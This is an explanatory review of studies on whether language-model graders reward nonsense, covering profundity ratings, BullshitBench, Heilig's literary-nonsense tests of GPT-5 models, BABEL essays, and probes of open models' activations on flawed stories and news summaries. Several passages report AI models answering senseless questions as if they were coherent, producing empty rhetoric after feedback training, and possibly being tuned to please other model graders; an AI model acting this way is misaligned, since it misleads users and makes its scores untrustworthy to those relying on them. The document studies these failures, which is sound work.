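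Many current models reason at length before they answer, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily make them stricter graders. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models judge whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, with the right answer supplied. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium changed neither the models' accuracy nor their leniency, meaning the share of their errors in which they accepted a wrong answer. But checking an answer against a key is very different from judging whether a sentence means anything.

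Temperature made no significant difference to the profundity ratings either, which is unsurprising for averages of many runs.

### Training on human feedback

Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made GPT-4 too generous. In this training, people compare a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people prefer replies that take their words seriously, the model could learn to find meaning where there is little.

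Only one comparison supports this idea. Llama 2 13B with human-feedback training rated every statement higher than the version without it. But the comparison involves a single model family, and the trained version had also learned from example conversations, which could have had the same effect.

Even without human-feedback training, Llama 2 rated the empty statements far higher than people did. In the paper's analysis, the gap between model and human ratings had an effect size of 0.80 for the trained version and 0.69 for the untrained one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human feedback may have raised Llama 2's ratings, but most of the gap was there without it. Flan-T5 and Vicuna also overrated the statements, and neither had human-feedback training of its own. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's conversations, so it could have acquired this tendency indirectly, but Flan-T5 was not trained on them.

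In a small follow-up, *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs*, Thomas (2026) ran 200 profound quotations, 200 computer-generated empty statements and 200 mundane ones through a newer open model, the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no human-feedback training. A simple classifier that used only the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) sorted the statements into the three groups with 98% accuracy. Thomas then asked the chat version how similar pairs of statements were. Its answers produced roughly the same groups, but with more overlap.

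Thomas suggests that feedback training may reward a model for treating abstract language as meaningful, and so blur the line between deep and empty statements. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared one version's activations with the other version's answers. The blurring could come from asking for answers instead of measuring activations. The 98% figure may also overstate how well the base model separates the two kinds of statement. Famous authors wrote the profound statements and a template produced the empty ones, so the classifier could have relied on style. Thomas collected no profundity ratings from either version.

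*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training models on human feedback increased empty rhetoric in their replies, along with weasel words and unverified claims. These models might also be more tolerant of empty rhetoric in other people's writing, but the study didn't test that.

Training on human feedback may therefore contribute to generous scores, but the evidence is too weak to call it the main cause. These comparisons also don't show why GPT-4 scored generously, because nobody outside OpenAI could test a version of it without that training.

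### Newer models and nonsense questions

The 3.70 comes from a 2023 model. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these ratings with GPT or Claude models from 2025 or 2026, and Thomas lists both families as subjects for future work. Tests of the GPT-5 models have used literary nonsense instead.

The closest evidence on other recent models comes from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Arena, which publishes rankings of chat models, reports results for more than 80 models. The models answered the questions rather than rating them, and the benchmark measured how often each model clearly identified a question as incoherent and declined to go along with it.

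| Model | Clearly rejected the nonsense |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |

More reasoning did not reliably help models detect nonsense, and it made several model families worse at it. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so the model uses the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense.

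Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models with human feedback, yet the best Claude model rejected nearly twice as many questions as the best GPT model. The effect of this training on a model's tolerance of nonsense must therefore depend heavily on which replies it rewards.

These percentages can't replace the profundity ratings. A model might answer a senseless question to be helpful and still give it a low score if asked. No human participants answered the questions. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, graded the replies, and the three agreed on the outcome about 80% of the time.

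A model can also wrongly dismiss a meaningful statement as empty. For *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected sentences that look like nonsense but carry an implied meaning, often a joke or a paradox with a point. The language models they tested frequently mistook these for shallow nonsense. A warning about empty statements could make that error more common, and Herrera-Berg and colleagues' ten motivational quotations would not have revealed it because they were all in plain language. Anyone who adds such a warning to a grading prompt should therefore also test the prompt on strange sentences that do mean something.

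## Literary-sounding nonsense and the GPT-5 models

Poems and novels often contain strange sentences that mean something, so it can be hard to tell when a grader is wrong to admire one. To address this, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with a text nobody would admire and made it stranger in steps. He published a first experiment in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and by March 2026 he had tested the GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.4.

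### A man, rain and a surveillance camera

Heilig's starting text was three short, plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. Heilig then swapped in words from several categories, including the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to score each version out of 10 for literary quality. The most extreme versions no longer mention the man, the rain or the street. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends with "Photons whispering prayers". According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, the models consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

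Length, predictability and correct grammar don't explain the scores well. The nonsense passage is only slightly longer than the plain one, at 17 words to 14. A preference for predictable text would have lowered the nonsense passage's score, since its perplexity must be high. Its grammar is also flawed, since "through cryptographic hash" lacks an article and "photons" has no finite verb.

The plain version is also dull, and a strict reader might give it a 2. Heilig asked for literary quality, not coherence, so a model that prefers an ornate passage to a flat one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. It is more informative to compare two ornate passages, only one of which makes sense. Suppose a third version reads "Rain silvered the street, and above the walking man a camera turned its head." A grader with ordinary taste would presumably score this above both of the others. If a grader scores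 the nonsensical version higher still, it is rewarding something other than good description.

Heilig changed the text gradually, which should provide such middle versions. AFP reports that the near-total nonsense scored highly but gives no scores, so it is unclear how strong the preference is or at what point it begins.

Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate the argument. The nonsense could raise or lower the evaluation, so no fixed correction would remove the effect. This result is more worrying than the literary scores because taste can't explain it. A meaningless phrase gives no one a reason to think better or worse of an argument. Xu and colleagues similarly found that chat models are vulnerable to empty padding.

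After the August experiment, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". This may reflect a deliberate change by OpenAI, as The Star suggests. The phrases had also been public for months, so later models could have learned them from his posts or the discussion of them. Either way, scores from a model that recognizes the phrases don't show how it would score new nonsense, so repeating the test would require new passages.

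### The missing human scores

AFP's account mentions no human readers. Without human scores, nobody can calculate an offset or a correlation, so the experiment shows a preference that looks wrong but doesn't measure disagreement with people. Most readers would probably rank the nonsense about photons below a competent sentence about rain. This isn't certain, because people can also be generous to impressive vocabulary, as the ratings of profound-sounding sentences showed.

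Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models evaluate passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, alongside versions written by GPT-4. They were studying bias about who wrote a passage, so the study doesn't show how either group treats nonsense. But its design would suit a direct comparison of people and models on Heilig's question, because Queneau also kept the events constant and changed the style.

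The results in AFP's report concern only OpenAI's models. They provide no evidence about how Claude would score the same passages.

The scores also don't show where the preference came from. In 2025 Heilig suspected that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to write what other language models rate highly. That would fit the ratings, but so would a simpler explanation, that the models tend to associate rare words and dark imagery with serious literature.

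### Would people be fooled too?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, accepts that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgment. But he told AFP that it wasn't clear to him "that it's so very different for human beings". He thinks almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases, so we should expect language models to have some too.

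A study of Czech poetry partly tests this reply. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) showed 126 readers short pieces of verse by people and by GPT-4.5. The human verse was either recent poetry from the magazine *Psí víno* or nonsense poetry by three well-known Czech authors. For the machine verse, the researchers cut each poem at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 for another stanza. They used both this stanza and the poet's own continuation, but no reader saw the two together.

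Readers rated each piece on several qualities in five steps from "no" to "yes", which the averages show ran from 0 to 4.

| Verse | Makes sense | Playful | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, by people | 1.71 | 2.56 | 1.01 |
| Modern, by people | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| Nonsense, by GPT-4.5 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 1.19 |
| Modern, by GPT-4.5 | 2.49 | 1.86 | 2.50 |

Readers found that the modern human poems made no more sense than the nonsense ones. The nonsense scored 0.10 higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true gap probably lies between 0.08 in favor of the modern poems and 0.28 in favor of the nonsense, so a large difference is unlikely.

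This seems at first to support Shevlin, because serious poets presumably meant something, yet readers gave them no more credit for meaning than they gave to nonsense. But a reader who sees only one stanza could easily miss what a poem is doing. In one of the modern poems, two old acquaintances reunite among tanks of jellyfish, whose dead bodies may allude to a war memorial outside the museum.

But if the Czech readers made an error, it was the opposite of GPT's. They gave both kinds of poem low marks for sense, so they may have missed the meaning in the difficult poems, while Heilig's models gave nonsense high marks for quality. The readers still told the two genres apart in other ways, finding the nonsense much more playful and less serious.

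"Nonsense" is a loose label here as well. T. R. Field's prayer to a god of the sewers consists almost entirely of invented words, but Emanuel Frynta's verse about a man who drinks five beers is clear. The average of 1.71 covers both gibberish and light verse that makes sense, so it can't show how readers respond to gibberish alone.

Beliefs about the author may matter more for Shevlin's case. Readers rated a piece's sense at 2.4 on average when they thought a person had written it, and 1.3 when they thought a machine had. Their guesses were right only 45.8% of the time. Marklová and colleagues can't tell whether the belief or the rating came first. Readers may look harder for meaning when they trust that a poet put it there, or they may assume a person wrote whatever they managed to understand. If the first explanation is right, people might rate Heilig's text about photons fairly highly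 if it carried a respected poet's name.

The study was also limited because its readers were university students and acquaintances of the researchers, nearly half of the readers rarely read poetry, and no language model rated the poems. A proper test of Shevlin's reply would give people Heilig's own passages, with the same question and ten-point scale.

Even if people turn out to be just as easy to fool, using models could be riskier in practice. A journal's three human reviewers may have different tastes, while three copies of one model share the same weakness. An author can also privately test hundreds of phrasings on a model before submitting. Shevlin warns that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", citing academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

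### The BABEL essays

Software gave high scores to meaningless prose long before chat models existed. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. E-rater, a scoring engine from the American testing company ETS, gave such essays high marks.

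E-rater's failure is easy to explain. The engine measures features of an essay, such as the length of its words and the number of grammatical errors, and combines them using weights derived from human scores:

$$\text{score} = w_0 + \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here f_k is the value of one feature and w_k is its weight. In essays by real students, these features tend to accompany good writing, so the formula predicts human scores fairly well. BABEL produced text that had these features but lacked the thought that normally comes with them.

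Nobody writes such a formula for a chat model, but training could teach it similar shortcuts. No published study seems to have tested GPT or Claude models on BABEL essays. Such a test would complement Heilig's because BABEL essays are several paragraphs long and most of their sentences are grammatical. ETS researchers later developed a filter to detect these essays. A filter like this can catch one known source of nonsense but miss new ones, as can a model that recognizes Heilig's phrases.

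### Are the models rewarding vocabulary?

Heilig changed words, so vocabulary is the obvious explanation for the scores. The best evidence against it is in Moëll's *What is Good?* (2026), which took the opposite approach and made admired prose worse. Moëll tested two open Chinese reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen's QwQ, but no GPT or Claude model, and had no human raters.

Moëll weakened the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and canonical passages by García Márquez, Woolf, Fitzgerald and Orwell, each in six ways. He replaced unusual words with common ones, broke varied sentences into uniform short ones, removed images, rewrote the prose in a neutral voice, simplified the structure, or made all five changes at once. Morrison's "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom" became "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger" in the version with simpler vocabulary, and "The house was bad. It had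 bad feelings" in the version with every change.

DeepSeek R1 scored everything five times, in separate runs, and QwQ scored everything once. The table shows the average number of points lost on a ten-point scale.

| What Moëll weakened | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
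| Everything | 5.64 | 3.80 |

DeepSeek R1's scores fell almost seven times as much when the structure was simplified as when the vocabulary was. QwQ shows broadly the same pattern, but its figures are not very reliable. Its scores fell more on average when only the voice was changed than when all the changes were made together, and the voice figure covers only four passages because one request failed.

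The averages combine very different results for different authors. Woolf's passage lost 5.7 points when Moëll neutralized its voice, while Orwell's lost only 0.4. Fitzgerald's lost 6.2 when its structure was neutralized. Neutralizing vocabulary lowered every passage's score only slightly, even though DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often praised precise word choice. The model's explanation of a score was therefore a poor guide to what would change it.

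Differences between the experiments could explain why these results seem to contradict Heilig's. Moëll replaced words with near-synonyms, which preserved the meaning, while Heilig's substitutions changed the meaning, images and sentence structure as well as the vocabulary. Heilig's plain starting text, three short statements in a row, also looks much like the prose Moëll produced by simplifying structure. If a model penalizes flat, choppy sentences, it would give both texts lower scores and might rate almost anything that sounds more literary above them.

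Moëll's other experiment also counts against a simple preference for long words and sentences. DeepSeek R1 scored 30 texts, ranging from literary classics to anonymous forum posts. The news reports were the hardest to read by a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables, but they received about 6 out of 10, while most of the literary passages received 9 or 10.

DeepSeek R1's scores may have reflected reputation as well as prose. In its reasoning, the model named the author or the work for six of the 30 texts, all of them literature or celebrated journalism. To test this, Moëll wrote imitations of five of the authors on new subjects. The imitations averaged 7.8 over repeated runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals, but they were presumably also worse writing, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of fame.

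Recognition might also have reduced the losses for vocabulary. "124 was mean" still opens with the house number from *Beloved*, so a model that knows the book could probably identify it. But recognition alone can't explain why the Morrison passage lost 1.7 points for voice and 0.5 for vocabulary, because the neutral-voice version keeps the number too.

None of Moëll's changes turned a passage into nonsense, so his study can't show whether DeepSeek R1 or QwQ would have noticed when Heilig's text stopped making sense. It does show that a change in a literary score after rewording isn't necessarily due to word choice. Heilig's substitutions would have to keep sentence structure fixed to isolate the effect of word choice.

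Moëll's repeated runs also corrected two of his first impressions. In a single run, simplifying the vocabulary had not lowered the score, and combining the changes had lowered it by slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. Over five runs, simplifying the vocabulary had a small but reliable effect, and the combined loss was well below the 8.1-point sum of the separate losses, probably because a score that has already dropped to 3 or 4 can't drop much more.

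### Challenging nonsense instead of scoring it

Claude's best result against nonsense comes from BullshitBench, which measures whether a model openly rejects a senseless question, not how it scores text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than GPT-5.4 on its 100 questions. Arena reports that the benchmark uses 13 techniques to make the questions look legitimate and draws them from software, finance, law, medicine and physics.

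Claude's lead is recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus pulled ahead towards the end of that year, rejecting more than 70% of the nonsense questions at first and more than 90% later. Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.5 rejected 78%, so the skill isn't unique to Claude.

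A model can notice nonsense without openly rejecting it. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique based on 8,000 published replies, describes a legal question about "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three graders gave the reply a zero, the same score a model gets for noticing nothing. The grading instructions require this because a user might still act on the answer.

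The distinction matters in principle but explains little of Claude's measured lead. A keyword search found explicit signs of detection in only 194 of the 3,242 failed replies, or 6%. When Ashita Orbis raised these replies to the middle grade, Anthropic's average rose from 1.352 to 1.364 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, and OpenAI's rose from 0.769 to 0.782, leaving the gap practically unchanged. However, a keyword search can't find cases where a model detected the problem without mentioning it, and a grader that returns only a number can't mention it.

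The critique also offers another possible explanation for why extra reasoning often made models worse at rejecting nonsense. With reasoning switched on, Claude's replies became slightly shorter on average, while those from other companies' models became longer. The rubric penalizes a reply when the rest of it outweighs the objection, which can happen when the reply is long. Across 25 comparisons, the change in length had a correlation of −0.38 with the change in score, so longer replies may account for part of the decline, but length leaves most of the variation unexplained.

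That explanation can't apply to Heilig's literary ratings, because the model had to give a score. His finding that reasoning did not remove the preference for nonsense is therefore harder to dismiss as a side effect of long replies.

The critique describes the graders' reliability as borderline, which seems too severe. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.664 when treating the three grades as unrelated labels and 0.796 when treating them as an ordered scale. The grades are ordered, so the second figure is appropriate. By the usual convention, an alpha of 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and 0.8 supports firm ones.

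Scoring a passage also differs from answering a question. A user who asks how to calculate fiduciary intensity needs to be told that the idea makes no sense, and Anthropic's models now usually do this. A request for a literary score implies that the passage is literature, where strange language is common. A model could therefore be quick to correct a false premise and still treat the photon passage as experimental verse. GPT-5.4, which took both tests, openly rejected about half of the senseless questions, yet it was among the models that Heilig found giving high literary scores to nonsense.

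## What models register in flawed stories and summaries, and what they score

A high score for a bad passage doesn't show whether the grader missed the fault or detected it and scored the passage high anyway. Researchers can also examine an open model's activations, and two 2026 studies did this while models rated self-contradictory stories and faulty news summaries. Neither study tested ChatGPT or Claude, because outsiders can't see those models' activations.

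### Mary and the cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair were nearly identical, except that one contained a planted contradiction. Eighteen pairs came from psychologists' experiments on reading, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude.

One pair is about a woman named Mary. In the coherent version, she never worries about her diet and sees no reason to eat nutritious food. In the incoherent version, she is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. Both versions then contain the sentence "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries" and finish the same way. Because that sentence is the same in both, any difference in how a model processes it must come from the earlier text.

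The team tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They also tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1.

They first measured the perplexity of the contradictory sentence. It was higher in the incoherent stories for all six models, just as an ungrammatical sentence is usually less probable than its grammatical version. On the original pairs that involve a character like Mary, Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity rose from 6.3 in the coherent stories to 11.7 in the incoherent ones.

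Next they trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a story is coherent. They trained each probe on most of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They kept both versions of each story in the same set, so a probe couldn't rely on memorized topics. At the end of the contradictory sentence, the probes were right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the end of the story, accuracy fell to 82% for the two large models and 60% to 68% for the small ones.

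Finally, the models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. The team used 30 prompts, combining three wordings with ten layouts.

| Model | Coherent stories | Incoherent stories | Difference between the means | Difference as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
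| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1 (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Several of the printed differences don't match the printed means, and rounding can't explain the mismatch for the two Llama 3.1 models. An appendix gives means for only the 18 original pairs, and these differ by 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.75 for the 70B model, so the printed difference of zero is probably a mistake. The main finding holds either way, since four of the six models lowered their ratings by less than a point.

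All six models rated the incoherent stories above 4, the neutral point. Nobody collected human ratings of these stories, so it is hard to say how low the ratings should have been. A reader might reasonably give a 5, Qwen3 8B's average, to a tidy story with one contradiction, but a drop of only 0.02 is much harder to justify.

Asking a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not solve the problem. The prompts may have contributed to it, because one of the three wordings told the model to "rate the quality of the story" and mentioned coherence only in the scale's labels. Every layout also put the question after the story. These models process text from left to right, so they processed the text about Mary's lunch before the question about consistency.

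De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not substantially improve the ratings. The results for the Llama model trained on R1 fit that conclusion, since it separated the stories no better than the ordinary Llama 8B. But Qwen3 8B lowered its ratings by 1.17 points, while Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its ratings by only 0.02. Qwen3 is also a newer generation, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Qwen3's written reasoning sometimes flagged contradictions where there were none. For one story, it flagged as odd that a man who goes for walks also exercises before and after them.

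### Broken traits and broken settings

Fifteen of the contradictions violate a character's established trait, as Mary's order does. The other ten violate the setting, such as a rainstorm during a vacation in the desert. Probes were generally more accurate on the setting violations, and perplexity rose by more points. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely on general knowledge about deserts, which doesn't include what a fictional Mary eats.

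The perplexity figures are weaker evidence than they seem that models react less to broken traits than to broken settings. Sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even in the coherent versions, so the same proportional increase adds more points. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity nearly doubled in both cases, from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings and from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits. Across the six models, the average increase was about 1.9 times for settings and 1.8 times for traits. The probes' accuracy is better evidence, but it rests on only ten setting pairs.

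The paper also reports that people show no such difference, based on how long readers in an earlier experiment spent on the critical sentence. Readers averaged 1,968 milliseconds for the setting stories and 1,914 for the trait stories, a gap that was not statistically significant. A fair comparison would measure how much each kind of contradiction slowed readers relative to the coherent version, but De Langis and colleagues did not test this because the original experiment wasn't designed for it. So people may also react more strongly to one kind of contradiction than the other.

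### Incoherent or merely surprising

A vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger is surprising as well as inconsistent, and the probes might detect only the surprise. To check, the team used a third version of the stories that explains away the contradiction. In Mary's case, her friend Joan overheard people at a party discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. This version still mentions a vegetarian, but the cheeseburger no longer contradicts anything.

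| What the probe had to tell apart | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| Incoherent and coherent | 80% to 92% |
| Incoherent and explained | 41% to 64% |
| Coherent and explained | 43% to 54% |

The probes mostly failed to separate the incoherent stories from the explained ones, which should have been easy if they had detected incoherence itself. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models may not represent coherence robustly. Surprise alone doesn't explain the results either, because the probes also failed to separate the explained stories from the coherent ones. They should have been able to do so if the order had remained surprising to the models after the explanation.

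The explained stories may fall somewhere between the other two kinds. That would resemble earlier reading experiments with people, in which an explanation reduced the effect of a contradiction without removing it. The sample is also small, which could cause a weak probe to fail at both comparisons.

### News summaries rated by experts and crowd workers

Unlike the story study, the summary study has a large set of human ratings. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B on SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 news summaries. Sixteen older summarizing systems produced the summaries, and nobody added errors on purpose. One summary of a soccer story names the wrong man as the substitute and ends with a stray "click here" advertisement.

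Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. The models scored each quality separately. The researchers took the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, rounded it to a whole number and compared it with the experts' median rating. The table shows the agreement between the two, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

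| Quality | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The models' figures come from 320 summaries that the researchers set aside for testing, and the human figures come from all 1,600. On coherence, Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts about as well as another expert did. On relevance, both models agreed with the experts slightly better than another expert did, although the human figure is a little too low because it compares each expert with only two others.

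The crowd workers agreed with one another but hardly agreed with the experts. *Rating Roulette* reports alphas of 0.48 to 0.51 among the crowd workers and 0.40 to 0.80 among the experts. The crowd workers' scores for the four qualities also rose and fell together, so they probably rated a general impression four times. A study that used the crowd workers as its standard would have reached a very different conclusion about the same two models.

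In their first round, the three experts agreed less than the crowd workers did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. Their alpha rose to 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings. The human ceiling for these summaries is therefore as high as it is partly because the experts revised their scores.

### How agreement on fluency fell below zero

The models' unrounded fluency scores had a weak positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings, 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5, so the negative alpha doesn't mean that they preferred the badly written summaries. Alpha was negative mainly because the models usually scored lower than the experts, whose median was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts to only 13% of the summaries, and Qwen 3.5 to 25%.

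An invented example shows how this produces a negative alpha. Suppose experts give nine summaries a 5 and a tenth a 4, while a model gives the nine a 3 and the tenth a 2. The order is identical. The squared difference between the two raters is 4 for every summary. If we instead draw pairs of scores at random from all twenty, the average squared difference is only about 2.295, because many pairs match. Alpha compares the two:

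$$\alpha = 1-\frac{4}{2.295} = -0.74$$

Other open models also agree with people more on how texts rank than on the scores themselves. In *SLMJury* (2026), the fluency scores of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with human ratings of SummEval summaries but a kappa (agreement on the scores beyond chance) of only 0.03.

The low fluency scores may come from the instructions. Under SummEval's definition of fluency, sentences should have no capitalization errors, and Haldar and colleagues also told the models to check for them. But the summaries are entirely in lowercase, often with stray spaces before the punctuation, so a model that follows the instructions literally will find an error in every sentence.

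The experts worked from the same definition and evidently ignored the lowercase. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of models as graders, notes that the experts assessed five summaries at a time, while models usually see one or two. Someone comparing five lowercase summaries has little reason to mark any of them down for it. The critique also found that, of three papers using SummEval, two gave their models different definitions of fluency and one gave none, so their fluency scores are hard to compare.

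Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric may have contributed to the low scores, but they did not restore the capital letters and score the summaries again. They trained a classifier on 13 surface features, including the share of capital letters, and it could not predict the experts' fluency ratings. This helps rule out that their probes succeeded by relying on formatting. The lowercase text may still have caused the low scores, because a fault in every summary would lower all the scores without helping anyone tell the summaries apart.

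### What the probes recovered

Haldar and colleagues then tried to predict the experts' ratings from the models' activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each quality, they kept the 42 to 87 features that were active unusually often for summaries the experts had rated high, or for those rated low. They trained probes on these features with 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320.

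| Quality | Gemma 3: own score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: own score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes agreed with the experts more closely than the models' own scores did in seven of the eight comparisons, although the gains on relevance could be noise. The largest gains were on fluency, where the probes did about as well as a third expert.

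This comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the models were not. The researchers therefore trained another predictor on the same ratings, using only the probabilities each model gave to the scores 1 to 5. It raised agreement on fluency to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. So the score probabilities alone were enough for about 80% of Gemma 3's improvement and 70% of Qwen 3.5's. The models' output already contained much of the information about fluency, but on a different scale from the experts'.

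The activations still added about 0.2 that recalibrating the output did not recover. But the features are hard to interpret. Published descriptions of those selected for Gemma 3 mention numbers and code rather than writing quality. The same 16 systems also wrote summaries in both the training and test sets, so some of the gain could have come from a probe detecting a system's style.

### Information a model may never use

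A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use when it scores a text. Llama has to keep track of vegetarians and cheeseburgers to predict the next word of Mary's story. A probe trained on labeled stories can learn that this combination is a sign of incoherence, even if Llama never uses it to rate a story. Testing the probe on new stories shows that it hasn't just memorized its training examples, but can't show that Llama uses the same information in its ratings.

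This objection applies less to the rise in perplexity, which comes from the model's own predictions and requires no training on labels. But the rise shows only that the model gave the sentence a lower probability. For both measurements, the researchers also knew which sentence to examine, information a grader doesn't have.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited activations while open models compared pairs of answers. Edits a little over halfway through a model's layers often flipped its verdict, so activations at that depth influence the result. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that the models use the particular information their probes found. The models whose verdicts changed at the earliest layers were not the ones where probes helped most.

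Their study also shows that surface features can easily inflate a probe's accuracy. One set of pairs matched each better answer with a worse one designed to look more impressive. On average, 50 models chose the better answer only 46% of the time, while probes reached 85%. But always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 80% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 69%, still well above the 51% they got with randomly shuffled labels.

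Probes gave no advantage when the models scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to ordinary grading. This seems to conflict with the gains on news summaries. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests an explanation, since it found that probes can recover information about quality when a model's output is poorly calibrated. The fluency scores for SummEval were badly calibrated, so a probe had a lot to correct. A probe can add little when the scores already reflect the information about quality inside the model.

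The gap between the internal signal and the stated score may therefore have different causes in the two studies. For fluency, most of the gap looks like a mismatch of scales. For the stories, part of the signal may be surprise instead of recognized incoherence, and some of it may fade before the model gives its rating. De Langis and colleagues support fading by noting that Llama 3.1 70B did best on both the end-of-story probe and the ratings. But Qwen 2.5 72B did equally well on that probe, and its ratings fell by only about 0.7 points.

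### GPT and Claude on flawed stories

Anyone could ask GPT and Claude models to rate the 25 story pairs, since the pairs are public and rating them doesn't require access to activations. No such ratings seem to have been published. The closest are in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), in which GPT-4.1-mini rated how smoothly passages written by models filled gaps in stories. On 300 passages, its coherence ratings had rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with those of two researchers. The researchers' agreement with each other was 0.72. The paper concludes that the difference is small, but 0.72 is a kappa, so it isn't directly comparable with the rank correlations. None of the passages had a planted fault.

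The best evidence on planted contradictions comes from yes-or-no answers. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) took facts from the opening of old short stories and had GPT models rewrite the later parts to contradict them. Human readers confirmed each plot hole. The researchers then asked models whether each story contained one. About half of the stories did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

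| Reader | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| o1 | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| English students | 76% | not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on the short stories, and OpenAI's models did somewhat worse. All of these models are now old, and the students' score comes from only nine people and 50 stories. On stories of a few thousand words, every model scored close to chance. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet but made little difference to o1.

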